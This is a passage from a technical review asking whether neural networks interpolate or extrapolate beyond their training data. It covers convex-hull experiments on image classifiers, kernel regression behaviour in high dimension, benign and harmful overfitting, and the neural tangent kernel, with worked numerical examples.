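Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Some were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, with first layers of different widths. Others were convolutional networks of different depths. All had a last hidden layer of 128 units. After freezing each trained network, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder on the activities of these 128 units. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, here of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units. The frozen network then classified the test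 images from the reconstructed activities instead of the real ones. If accuracy stayed the same, the middle layer had kept the information the classifier needed.

Bonnasse-Gahot first checked the method on artificial data with ten Gaussian classes, whose centres lay in a space of known dimension rotated into 32 input dimensions. Accuracy with reconstructed activities rose until the number of units in the middle layer matched the true dimension, then levelled off.

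On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a middle layer of eight units, and sometimes four, was enough to match the original accuracy. Better networks needed fewer units. With up to eight units, nearly all test images were inside the convex hull of the training images in that layer's coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot concluded from this that the networks interpolate, even by Balestriero and colleagues' definition.

With 16 units, about half the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could test whether being inside improves accuracy. A logistic regression predicted whether the network classified an image correctly from whether the image was inside and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the stronger predictor. Images close to a training image were more often classified correctly, whether they were inside or outside. Being inside also helped somewhat in the MNIST perceptrons,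 but not reliably across the other networks and distance measures. The effect of distance was stronger in better networks, and it did not hold for some distance measures in the perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers.

This is the most direct evidence on whether hull membership matters for accuracy, but it comes from a network with only ten classes. Such a network computes ten scores as weighted sums of the 128 activities in its last hidden layer, and its prediction depends only on the differences between the scores. Nine well-chosen weighted sums of those activities are therefore always enough to preserve every prediction, which makes the small number of dimensions less surprising. A network with 1,000 classes could need far more dimensions.

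The autoencoder's coordinates are also not unique. If the middle layer produced t³ + t instead of t, the rest of the autoencoder could undo the change and reconstruct the activities equally well. With several units, however, such changes can move points into or out of the convex hull. In eight dimensions, the hull of tens of thousands of training points would also contain most new points from almost any smooth distribution.

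The two sets of measurements agree quite well. Balestriero and colleagues found 90% to 95% of test images inside with ten trained features and 21% to 52% with 20. Bonnasse-Gahot found nearly all inside with eight coordinates and about half with 16. The researchers disagree about whether the few coordinates or the whole layer should count.

### What predicts errors

Yousefzadeh replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point, in pixel space, of the training set's convex hull, and the network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. These points are blends of training photographs that look vague, and Yousefzadeh and Mollick expect that people would struggle with them too. The result shows that predictions can be inaccurate even inside the hull. It doesn't show that being outside is an advantage, since the blends are unlike any photograph the network was trained on.

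In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) ran the same experiment in feature space, with 64 features. All test images were outside the hull there too, but moving them to its nearest point did not change accuracy. For 78.3% of test images, the hull was closer than the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The training images that made up the nearest point had the same label as the test image 78% of the time, against 27% in pixel space.

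In the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), François Chollet and Matthew Watson append 784 random numbers to the 784 pixels of each MNIST digit and train a small network on the result. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the random numbers alone put every held-out image about 7 units from the hull. For comparison, a typical digit is about 9 units from a blank image. The network's accuracy is only about one percentage point lower than that of a network trained with 784 zeros appended instead. Chollet and Watson use the example to illustrate overfitting, but it also shows that distance from the hull reduces accuracy only slightly if it lies in directions that the network learns to ignore.

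The clearest evidence outside image classification comes from physics. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict the energies and forces in groups of atoms. They described each atom's surroundings with a long list of numbers, kept the most important combinations of these (the principal components), and used the linear programme to check which test points fell inside the convex hull of the training data. With two components, every test point was inside. With 10 to 20, almost none were, even when the test data came from the same simulation as the training data. In one collection of datasets, many of the points that remained inside were exact copies of training points.

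Zeni and colleagues then trained a linear model on different numbers of components. Accuracy improved as the share of test points inside the hull fell, and was best only with enough components to put most of them outside. The error did track the density of training points around the test point, which they estimated from its nearest neighbours. The strength of this relationship varied with the system, the model and the way of describing the atoms.

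The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) also argues against using the hull as a test in this field, because in high dimension it labels most points as out of distribution. The hull can still be useful in a few meaningful coordinates, however. *Identification of high-reliability regions* built hulls around the accurate predictions, using the five features that mattered most to its models, to mark where the models could be trusted.

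There is also some evidence that distance from the hull affects accuracy. Yousefzadeh and Mollick describe a 2020 experiment by Webb and colleagues with simple shapes that varied in brightness, size and position. Networks did worse on shapes farther outside the hull of the training shapes. But these test shapes differed systematically from the training shapes, whereas ordinary test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

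### LeCun, Chollet and Marcus

In their 2021 paper, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argue that current models work well although almost every new input is outside the convex hull of the training data, so being inside or outside it is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises. They call for better geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that do track performance. Their evidence supports the argument well, because if nearly all test images are outside the hull, hull membership can't separate the images a network gets right from the ones it gets wrong. But the evidence doesn't show whether networks can handle new kinds of input, since the test images in these datasets are of the same kind as the training images.

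Chollet holds that networks interpolate along a learned surface. In his view, natural data lie on a low-dimensional curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible inputs. Training gradually fits a smooth function to this manifold, so the network can handle a new input by relating it to others nearby on the manifold. *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, 2017) calls the result "local generalization" and contrasts it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can deal with unfamiliar situations by reasoning about them. The 2025 book still advises readers never to expect more than "crude interpolation between its training samples" from a deep learning model.

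Bonnasse-Gahot's results support this view for small image classifiers, where closeness to training data predicts success. The view is harder to test for larger models, because nobody knows the coordinates of the surface. If any success can count as interpolation on some suitable surface, the view explains little. In 2017 Chollet also predicted from it that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into working code, which AI systems now do routinely.

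Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues that they need a great deal of data and fail on inputs outside it. In work from 1998, he trained networks to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks failed to copy odd numbers. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so if the last digit is always 0 in training, the weights attached to it never change.

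This example is compatible with the hull measurements. An odd number is outside the flat space that the even numbers span, and therefore also outside their hull, which is the case Ord calls hyperpolation. A new photograph of a cat is outside the hull of the training photographs, but the training data vary in all the ways that matter for recognising it. Bonnasse-Gahot sides with Marcus and Chollet because the networks in that study became less accurate as test images got farther from the training images. Balestriero and colleagues' measurements don't contradict this, and much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "extrapolation". Separate evidence addresses how networks behave on inputs far from their training data.

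### Diffusion models and language models

Recent work on larger models mostly replaces the hull with some measure of distance. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies one to SiT-XL, an image generator trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images, then generates new images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Each noisy training image is a scaled training image αx plus Gaussian noise of scale σ in d dimensions, so its distance from αx is almost exactly σ√d. The model is therefore trained only on thin shells around the scaled training images.

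The paper divides the actual distance by σ√d and checks whether the result is close to 1 for any training image. This ratio stays very close to 1 during training but moves away from 1 early in generation, and the model spends most of the process outside the region it was trained on. This is a stronger form of extrapolation than being outside the hull, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only works close to its training inputs. The model's inputs could still be close to training inputs in some learned set of coordinates, which the test did not examine.

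For language models, hull membership is uninformative in the most obvious coordinates, where each word of a text is a list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary. Every text of a given length is then a corner of a high-dimensional solid. A corner is never an average of other corners, so a text is inside the hull of the training texts only if it is one of them. Internal activations have a similar problem, because most language models repeatedly rescale them to a fixed length. The rescaled vectors lie on a sphere, apart from a learned stretch that doesn't affect hull membership, so any new one is outside the hull.

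*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) instead defines extrapolation by how far a text is from the set of possible training texts. It measures uncertainty by how badly a model of a given type can do on texts up to a distance δ away, even if it is perfect on that set. This uncertainty is zero at δ = 0 and grows with δ. The answer again depends on the choice of distance.

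Language models convert each word into a vector before processing it. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested six open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, on vectors along the straight line between those of two words. If the models simply interpolated, the probability of a given output should stay between its values for the two words. In about 20% of cases it fell outside that range by more than 0.05. These inputs were all inside the hull of the two word vectors, so even there a simple average of known answers doesn't describe what the models do.

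*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) still treats the hull as a hard limit. It predicts that language models will fail catastrophically when asked for scientific data with parameter combinations outside the hull of their training examples, and that fine-tuning can only enlarge the hull. Its example is an electrical short-circuit experiment for which a model produced badly wrong data. With only a few physical parameters, the hull is at least a meaningful region, as it was for the materials data. But one failure outside the hull doesn't show that being outside caused it, since training examples may also be sparse in that region.

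## How do kernel regressors predict, and what does high dimension do to them?

How a new input's distance from the training data affects a prediction depends on the formula that produces the prediction. That formula is hard to follow for a deep network, but the Nadaraya-Watson estimator and kernel ridge regression are simple enough to work through by hand. They show what a fixed kernel does when the training inputs are far away.

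### Nadaraya-Watson as a ratio of density estimates

Suppose inputs and labels follow a joint probability density p(x, y). The prediction at x with the smallest expected squared error is the mean label of all inputs at x:

m(x) = ∫ y p(x, y) dy / ∫ p(x, y) dy

Nobody knows p, but a kernel density estimate approximates it by placing a small bump of probability on each training example:

p̂(x, y) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) L(y − yᵢ)

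Here K spreads the example over nearby inputs, and L is a symmetric bump of area 1 that spreads it over nearby labels. The integral of L(y − yᵢ) over y is therefore 1, and the integral of y L(y − yᵢ) is yᵢ. When p̂ replaces p, the numerator becomes (1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ and the denominator becomes (1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ). The factors 1/n cancel, leaving the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which depends on K but not on the shape of L.

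If K is never negative, the weights on the labels are non-negative and sum to one. The prediction therefore always lies between the smallest and largest training labels, even when x is far outside the convex hull of the training inputs.

### Kernel ridge regression as least squares

Kernel ridge regression starts from a linear model on the features, f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, and chooses w to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩)² + λ‖w‖²

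We can split w into a combination of the training feature vectors φ(xᵢ) and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part has no effect on the predictions at the training inputs and only adds to the penalty, so it is zero at the minimum. Hence w = Σᵢ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ). Fitting f therefore only requires finding the n numbers αᵢ, even if there are infinitely many features.

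In terms of α, the predictions at the training inputs are Gα, with G the table of kernel values as before, and the penalty is λαᵀGα. Setting the gradient to zero gives

G[(G + λnI)α − y] = 0

which α = (G + λnI)⁻¹y solves. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution tends to the smallest w that fits every label exactly, provided an exact fit exists. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) shows that gradient descent on the squared error finds this same solution if it starts from w = 0, without any penalty.

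The prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, with w(x) = (G + λnI)⁻¹k(x)

where k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Nadaraya-Watson has the same form, with k(x) divided by its sum in place of w(x). Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, call Nadaraya-Watson a "direct" smoother and say that kernel ridge regression instead estimates an inverse model of the training data. The inverse corrects for similarities among the training inputs themselves. Its weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the prediction can leave the range of the labels.

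### Three points on a line

Let the training inputs be 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 1 and 2, and let the new input be 3. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the kernel values between 3 and the training inputs are

e^(−9/2) = 0.011, e^(−2) = 0.135, e^(−1/2) = 0.607

The kernel values sum to 0.753. Nadaraya-Watson divides each value by this sum to get the weights 0.015, 0.180 and 0.806, and predicts 0.180 × 1 + 0.806 × 2 = 1.79.

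For kernel ridge regression with λ = 0, the table G has ones on the diagonal, 0.607 for neighbouring inputs and 0.135 for the pair 0 and 2. Solving Gα = y gives α = (−0.172, −0.195, 2.141), and the prediction is

−0.172 × 0.011 − 0.195 × 0.135 + 2.141 × 0.607 = 1.27

In terms of the labels, the weights are 0.22, −0.55 and 0.91, which sum to 0.58.

The two methods differ more at 10. All three kernel values are tiny there, at most e^(−32). Nadaraya-Watson divides by their sum, so only their ratios matter, and the value for the training input 2 is about 5,000 times the next largest. The prediction is therefore the label of the nearest training input, 2. Kernel ridge regression doesn't divide by the sum, so its prediction falls to 0.

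With the linear kernel K(x, z) = xz, the ridgeless solution is α = (0, 0.2, 0.4), so f(x) = x(0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) = x, which predicts 3 at x = 3 and 10 at x = 10. The table adds two cases: the linear kernel in Nadaraya-Watson, and a Gaussian kernel of width 10.

| Method and kernel | Prediction at 3 | Prediction at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaraya-Watson, Gaussian of width 1 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| Nadaraya-Watson, Gaussian of width 10 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
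| Nadaraya-Watson, linear | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Ridgeless kernel regression, Gaussian of width 1 | 1.27 | 0.00 |
| Ridgeless kernel regression, Gaussian of width 10 | 2.97 | 6.98 |
| Ridgeless kernel regression, linear | 3.00 | 10.00 |

The last three predictors fit all three labels exactly, so we can't use the training data to choose between them, yet at 10 they predict 0, 7 and 10. Outside the data, the kernel determines the prediction. The linear kernel is right if the labels follow a straight line, and the narrow Gaussian is closer if the labels return to zero.

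Following a trend beyond the data can also amplify noise in the labels. At 3, the Gaussian kernel of width 10 puts weights of about 0.99, −2.94 and 2.96 on the labels, close to the 1, −3 and 3 that continue a parabola through three points. If each label has independent noise, the noise in this prediction is 4.3 times as large as in a single label. For Nadaraya-Watson with width 1, it is 0.83 times as large.

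### Distances and error rates

In high dimension, almost every new input is like the 3 in this example, with no training inputs close by. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the squared distance between two points averages 2d and has a standard deviation of √(8d). In 100 dimensions, nearly all distances are therefore close to 14. Among a million training points, the nearest to a typical new point is still about 10 units away. In two dimensions, the nearest would be about 0.002 away, compared with a typical distance of 1.8.

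Because distances concentrate in this way, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 has a typical value of e^(−100) in 100 dimensions, so ridgeless kernel regression predicts almost exactly zero at any new input. A kernel of width 10 has values mostly between 0.32 and 0.42, so Nadaraya-Watson predicts close to the average of all the labels. No width in between makes many training points both near and informative.

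The classical error rates show the same problem. Suppose the kernel averages over training points within a distance h of x. About nh^d points are in range, up to a constant, so the noise contributes an error of order 1/(nh^d). If the target function has smoothness s, meaning roughly that it has s bounded derivatives, averaging over a ball of radius h contributes a squared error of order h^(2s). The two are equal at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and the total error is then of order

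n^(−2s/(2s+d))

This is the best rate that any method can guarantee for all functions of smoothness s. For s = 2 and d = 1, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data. For d = 100, it takes about 67 million (2²⁶) times as much. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, point out that a guarantee of this kind needs n to be exponential in d, whereas modern applications typically have d of at least 100 and n between 10⁴ and 10⁸.

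The dimension in this rate can be smaller than the number of input coordinates. Schafgans and Zinde-Walsh (2026), in *Multivariate kernel regression in vector and product metric spaces*, proved that Nadaraya-Watson converges faster when the inputs have a fractal distribution or depend on a few common factors, because the number of training points within distance h then shrinks more slowly than h^d as h decreases. Conn and Li (2017), in *An Oracle Property of The Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Estimator*, showed that fitting a matrix of widths to the data can mitigate the curse of dimensionality if the target depends on only a few directions, though the kernel is then learned rather than fixed.

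### Nadaraya-Watson with exponentially many examples

Since Nadaraya-Watson needs exponentially many examples, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan studied what it predicts when it has them. They set n = e^(cd) for a fixed c and let d grow, so that ln n grows in proportion to d. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d. The kernel is exp(γ⟨x, z⟩), which on a sphere is a Gaussian kernel of width 1/√γ, apart from a constant factor that cancels. The target depends on a single direction w, also of length √d:

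f(x) = g(⟨w, x⟩/d)

The calculation sorts the training points by their overlap t = ⟨x, xᵢ⟩/d with the new input x, which is 1 for a copy of x and 0 for a point at right angles to it. The share of points with an overlap of about t is roughly (1 − t²)^(d/2), the same factor that governs how many points enclose a new one in a ball. Each such point gets the weight e^(γdt). Together, the points with overlap t therefore contribute a total weight of about e^(dφ(t)), with

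φ(t) = c + γt + ½ ln(1 − t²)

Because d multiplies φ, the points near its maximum outweigh all the others. Without further limits the maximum is at

r = (√(1 + 4γ²) − 1) / 2γ

But there may be no training points with that overlap. The expected number of points with overlap t drops below one when t exceeds √(1 − e^(−2c)), so r can't exceed that value. When γ is small (a wide kernel), r is smaller and exponentially many points share the weight. Once γ exceeds e^(2c)√(1 − e^(−2c)), the few closest points have nearly all the weight, and narrowing the kernel further doesn't change r.

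The points that dominate the average have overlap r with x and are otherwise randomly placed. Their overlap with w is therefore close to r times the overlap of x with w. This gives the main result:

prediction at x ≈ g(r⟨w, x⟩/d)

The estimator returns the target's value at rx, a point closer to the centre, rather than at x. For a target that is linear in x, r = 0.5 makes every prediction half of what it should be. With d = 100, reaching r = 0.5 takes about 1.8 million training points even with the best kernel width, and reaching r = 0.9 takes about 10³⁶.

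Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan tested the formula in simulations with up to 200 dimensions and 485 million training points, using g(t) = |t| and a smooth step. The deviations from the formula shrank about as fast as 1/√d or faster. In one setting, with c = 0.1 and γ = 1, the formula gives r = 0.43.

The derivation uses methods from statistical physics, is not a rigorous proof, and applies to a fixed input x. A typical input on the sphere has an overlap with w of only about 1/√d, where smaller corrections matter, so the formula for the average error over a test set is a conjecture. If g scales as a known power of its argument, dividing the prediction by that power of r removes the shrinkage. If the target grows exponentially with the dimension, the prediction no longer has this simple form.

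### What kernel ridge regression learns from d^k examples

Kernel ridge regression needs far fewer examples than this to learn a simple function. Ghorbani and colleagues determined which part of a target it learns when n is a power of d. Their inputs are also uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d, and their kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs together doesn't change its value. On a sphere, every such kernel has the form h(⟨x, z⟩/d). Examples include the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and the tangent kernel of a very wide fully connected network.

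Any target function on the sphere is a sum of parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, where the part of degree k is a polynomial uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that if n is well above d^k and well below d^(k+1), kernel ridge regression learns the parts of degree up to k almost perfectly and nothing of the rest, so its test error approaches the squared size of the rest as d grows. A graph of the error against ln n/ln d therefore looks like a staircase, with a drop near each whole number. No other choice of weights on the kernel functions K(x, xᵢ) gives a lower error in this limit.

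A counting argument explains the lower bound. For inputs with 100 coordinates, the purely degree-three polynomials form a 171,600-dimensional space. A predictor built from n training points is a combination of n functions, so its degree-three part lies in a subspace of at most n dimensions. Because the kernel and the inputs have no preferred direction, this subspace is randomly oriented within the larger space. On average it captures at most n/171,600 of any given degree-three target, which is under 6% for n = 10,000. For inputs with as many coordinates as a CIFAR photograph, 50,000 examples capture on average at most about 1% of a purely quadratic target and 0.001% of a purely cubic one.

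Ghorbani and colleagues give the example x₁³ − 3x₁, which depends on a single coordinate. No rotation-invariant kernel method beats a constant prediction on it until n approaches d³, which is a million in 100 dimensions. The function x₁³ can be partly learned with fewer examples, because about 60% of its variance comes from its linear part, 3x₁. Kernel ridge regression learns that part once n is well above d, but the remaining 40% also needs d³ examples.

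The same barrier doesn't apply to a network. Under some technical conditions, gradient descent on a single neuron can learn a target of the same form, σ(⟨w, x⟩), from about d ln d examples. For the same target, a rotation-invariant kernel method given d^k examples, for any fixed k, has an error that doesn't shrink to zero as d grows, unless σ is a polynomial.

### How general the barrier is

The staircase depends on the data as well as the kernel. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (Donhauser, Wu and Yang, 2021) extended the bias towards low-degree polynomials to a wide range of input distributions and several ways of scaling the kernel. The exact degree at which learning stops is harder to prove. An early result by El Karoui covers the case where n is proportional to d. Two different inputs then have a normalised inner product of about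 1/√d, and h is almost linear over such small values. The table G is therefore close to that of a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity matrix, so the method behaves like linear regression.

For n = d^q with larger q, researchers expect the limit to be degree q, rounded down. According to Kaushik, Romberg and Muthukumar's *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025), earlier work had proved this only for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or over the corners of a cube. Under weaker assumptions, the proven limit was 2q. The paper proved the expected limit for Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions, and lowered the proven limit to 4q/3 for Gaussian data with unequal variances. With d³ examples, the 4q/3 limit rules out learning beyond degree 4, while the expected limit is degree 3. *Large Dimensional Kernel Ridge Regression*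 (2026) reports that most exact results still concern inner-product kernels on the sphere, and that the Gaussian kernel on other data remains largely unexplored.

Unequal variances can also make learning much easier. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) studied Gaussian data in which the variance of the j-th direction falls as j^(−ν), roughly as it does for images. They showed that the number of examples needed depends on the effective dimension, which is about d^(1−ν) for ν below 1. In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) worked out the consequences for polynomial kernels. If the target varies mostly along the highest-variance directions, its degree-k part becomes learnable at about d^(k(1−ν)) examples instead of d^k. With ν = ½ and d = 3,072, a cubic part would need on the order of 170,000 examples, compared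 with 29 billion if the variances were equal.

For ν above 1, the effective dimension stays finite however large d becomes. The staircase is therefore a kind of worst case, in which the distribution of the inputs doesn't indicate which directions matter. Real images vary more in some directions than in others, but this is a property of the inputs alone. A fixed kernel gains nothing from it if the target depends on a direction in which the inputs barely vary.

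### Fitting every label exactly

Nadaraya-Watson with a Gaussian kernel doesn't reproduce its training labels. In the example with three points, it predicts 1.50 at the training input 2, whose label is 2. It does reproduce them if the kernel is singular, meaning that it grows to infinity as the distance shrinks to zero. The standard example is

K(x, z) = ‖x − z‖^(−a)

for some a > 0, which Donald Shepard used in 1968 to draw smooth surfaces through scattered measurements. At a training input xᵢ, both the top and the bottom of the Nadaraya-Watson fraction are infinite, but, as Belkin notes, the infinities cancel. Multiplying both by ‖x − xᵢ‖^a shows that the prediction tends to yᵢ as x approaches xᵢ.

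Far from the data, a singular kernel's prediction approaches the plain average of the labels, because the distances to the training points become nearly equal in proportion. With a = 1 and the labels 0, 1 and 2, the prediction is 1.36 at 3 and 1.07 at 10, approaching the average of 1. The narrow Gaussian's prediction instead approaches 2, the label of the nearest point.

Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018) proved in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* that fitting noisy labels exactly, and so reproducing their noise, need not harm predictions. Statisticians had long assumed that it must. Their kernel is ‖x − z‖^(−a) within a distance h and zero beyond it, with a less than d/2. The estimator fits every noisy label, yet for targets of smoothness s up to 2 and inputs whose density is bounded above and away from zero, its error is at most of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), the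 best possible rate.

The proof bounds the bias and the error from noise separately. Only training points within distance h affect the prediction, so the bias is no larger than for an ordinary kernel. The noise contributes an error of order 1/(nh^d), as before, provided that the square of the kernel has a finite integral, which requires a < d/2.

A rough calculation shows why fitting the training data exactly does little harm. Suppose m training points are within range of x. One of them outweighs the others combined only if x is within about m^(−1/a) of it, measured in units of h. The predictor is therefore an ordinary smooth estimate with a narrow spike at each training input. Together the m spikes fill about m^(1−d/a) of the neighbourhood, which is less than 1/m when a < d/2, so a new input rarely lands on one. The rate still suffers from the curse of dimensionality, so in 100 dimensions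 this method is optimal but useless without some lower-dimensional structure.

### When exact fitting does harm

The cutoff h must shrink as the data grow. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak showed in 1998 that if a = d, the estimator is consistent without a cutoff, meaning that its error tends to zero as n grows. *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) extended this result to smooth curved surfaces.

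Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, studied other values of a without a cutoff. Their labels are −1 or 1, each flipped with probability p, and the predicted class is the sign of the weighted average. They measured how often the prediction differs from the true, unflipped class in the limit of infinitely many examples.

| Exponent a | Type of overfitting | Error with unlimited data |
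|---|---|---|
| Below d | Catastrophic | Can stay above a fixed level, even with almost no noise |
| Equal to d | Benign | Zero |
| Above d | Tempered | Roughly in proportion to p at most, but not zero |

In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest training point grows like i^(1/d), so that point's weight falls like i^(−a/d). If a > d, these weights have a finite sum, so a fixed number k of nearest neighbours determines the prediction. The prediction can be wrong only if at least one of the k labels was flipped, which happens with probability at most kp. It is certainly wrong if all k were flipped, which happens with probability p^k, so the error never reaches zero.

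If a < d, the sum keeps growing as more neighbours are included, and the far points dominate it. Barzilai and colleagues constructed a case in which a shell of class 1 surrounds a small ball of class −1. The shell contains so many more points that they outweigh the ball's own, and nearly every new input in the ball is misclassified. At a = d, the weight of the i-th nearest neighbour falls like 1/i, so each doubling of the number of neighbours adds the same amount to the total, and neither the nearest few points nor the many distant ones dominate.

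Their simulations match this. In one dimension, with 2,000 examples and 10% of the inputs in the minority class, the error for a < 1 quickly rose to 10% at every noise level, because the predictor got the whole minority class wrong. For a > 1 the error rose gradually, and it rose less when there was less noise. On the surface of a sphere in three dimensions, the best exponent was 2, the intrinsic dimension. They therefore advise that when the intrinsic dimension is unknown, an exponent that is too large is safer than one that is too small.

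These results don't contradict the theorem of Belkin and colleagues, in which a is below d/2, because the cutoff in that theorem excludes the distant points that cause the catastrophe.

Ridgeless kernel regression also fits every label, but with noisy labels and a fixed dimension it is usually inconsistent. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) reviews several such results, along with work in which a suitable choice of width restores consistency. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, describes earlier results as evidence that benign overfitting requires high dimension.

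Ghorbani and colleagues found that in high dimension, fitting the training data exactly adds almost no test error. Between two steps of the staircase, kernel ridge regression reaches its lowest possible error for every λ below some threshold, including values close to zero, even when the labels are noisy. The high-degree parts of the kernel are tiny for any two different inputs but not for an input paired with itself. They therefore add roughly a multiple of the identity matrix to G, which acts as a ridge penalty even when λ is zero.

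This protection fails when n is close to a whole-number power of d. The number of examples there roughly matches the number of polynomials of some degree, and fitting every example exactly amplifies the noise. *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) shows that exact fitting is inconsistent at these sizes, and that at other sizes, whether it is optimal depends on how smooth the target is. Rizzi and colleagues found that the peaks in the error due to noise remain at whole-number powers of d when the variances are unequal, but shrink as the inequality grows.

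## When is a trained network the same as regression with a fixed kernel?

Every neural network trained by gradient descent has a kernel, computed from its gradients, that usually changes as its parameters change. If the network is very wide, its weights are scaled in a particular way and the learning rate is small, the kernel hardly changes. The trained network then makes nearly the same predictions as ridgeless regression with that kernel, apart from an offset left by its random starting weights.

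### From gradient descent to kernel regression

Let f(x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, and ∇f(x) the gradient of that output with respect to θ. The loss is half the sum of squared errors on the training set. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the parameters follow a smooth path, the gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate ⟨∇f(x), dθ/dt⟩, so

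df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, z) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(z)⟩

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the tangent kernel, K, in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). If the output for one training photograph is too low, gradient descent raises it and also raises the output for every other photograph with a similar gradient.

This equation is exact for any differentiable network, but K changes as θ does. (A theorem covered in the next section keeps the changing kernel and needs no condition on width.) To get a fixed kernel, we expand the network to first order around its initial parameters θ₀:

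f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

The right-hand side is still nonlinear in x, but it is linear in θ, so it is a linear model with one feature per parameter. Its tangent kernel therefore stays equal to the initial kernel.

The equation now has an exact solution. Let G be the table of initial kernel values between training inputs, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and f₀(X) the initial outputs at the training inputs. The training errors r satisfy dr/dt = −Gr, so r(t) = e^(−Gt) r(0). Substituting this into the equation for f(x) and integrating over time gives

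f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ (I − e^(−Gt)) (y − f₀(X))

If G is invertible, e^(−Gt) vanishes as t grows, and training ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is ridgeless kernel regression on the part of the labels that the initial function leaves unexplained, with the initial function added back.

### A kernel small enough to work out

Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, derives the kernel of a simple network with m hidden neurons:

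f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)

The output weights aⱼ stay fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the vectors wⱼ. The gradient with respect to wⱼ is aⱼσ′(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)x/√m. If σ replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU function), σ′ is 1 for a neuron that is active and 0 otherwise. The tangent kernel is therefore ⟨x, z⟩ times the share of neurons that are active for both x and z. With random Gaussian weights and m going to infinity, this becomes

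K(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩ (π − angle between x and z) / 2π

Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 0, and the new input is at 60 degrees from the first and 30 degrees from the second. Each training input has a kernel value of ½ with itself and 0 with the other, so G⁻¹ = 2I. The new input's kernel values with the two training inputs are 0.167 and 0.361. If the initial function is zero, the trained network predicts 2 × (0.167 × 1 + 0.361 × 0) = 0.33.

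If the random initial function is instead 0.2 and −0.1 at the training inputs and 0.3 at the new one, the prediction is 0.64. The network still fits both labels exactly, so the difference comes only from the random starting weights. Averaging over many random starting weights brings the prediction back to 0.33. Sutherland also mentions shrinking the network's output or choosing symmetric starting weights that make the initial function zero.

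For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build the limiting kernel one layer at a time:

K_(L+1)(x, z) = K_L(x, z) · Ṡ(x, z) + S(x, z)

S is a constant for the biases plus the average of σ(u)σ(v), where u and v are the values that a random neuron in the last hidden layer receives for x and z. Ṡ is the same average with σ′ in place of σ, without the constant. The S term comes from training the last layer, and the term containing Ṡ comes from training the layers below it. The limiting kernel depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the labels.

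### Why the kernel stays constant

In Sutherland's network, the gradient for each neuron has size about 1/√m, so each wⱼ moves by only about 1/√m during training. This changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m per neuron, so m neurons together change it by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. The kernel is an average over neurons. If σ is smooth, each term shifts by about 1/√m, so the kernel shifts by at most about that much.

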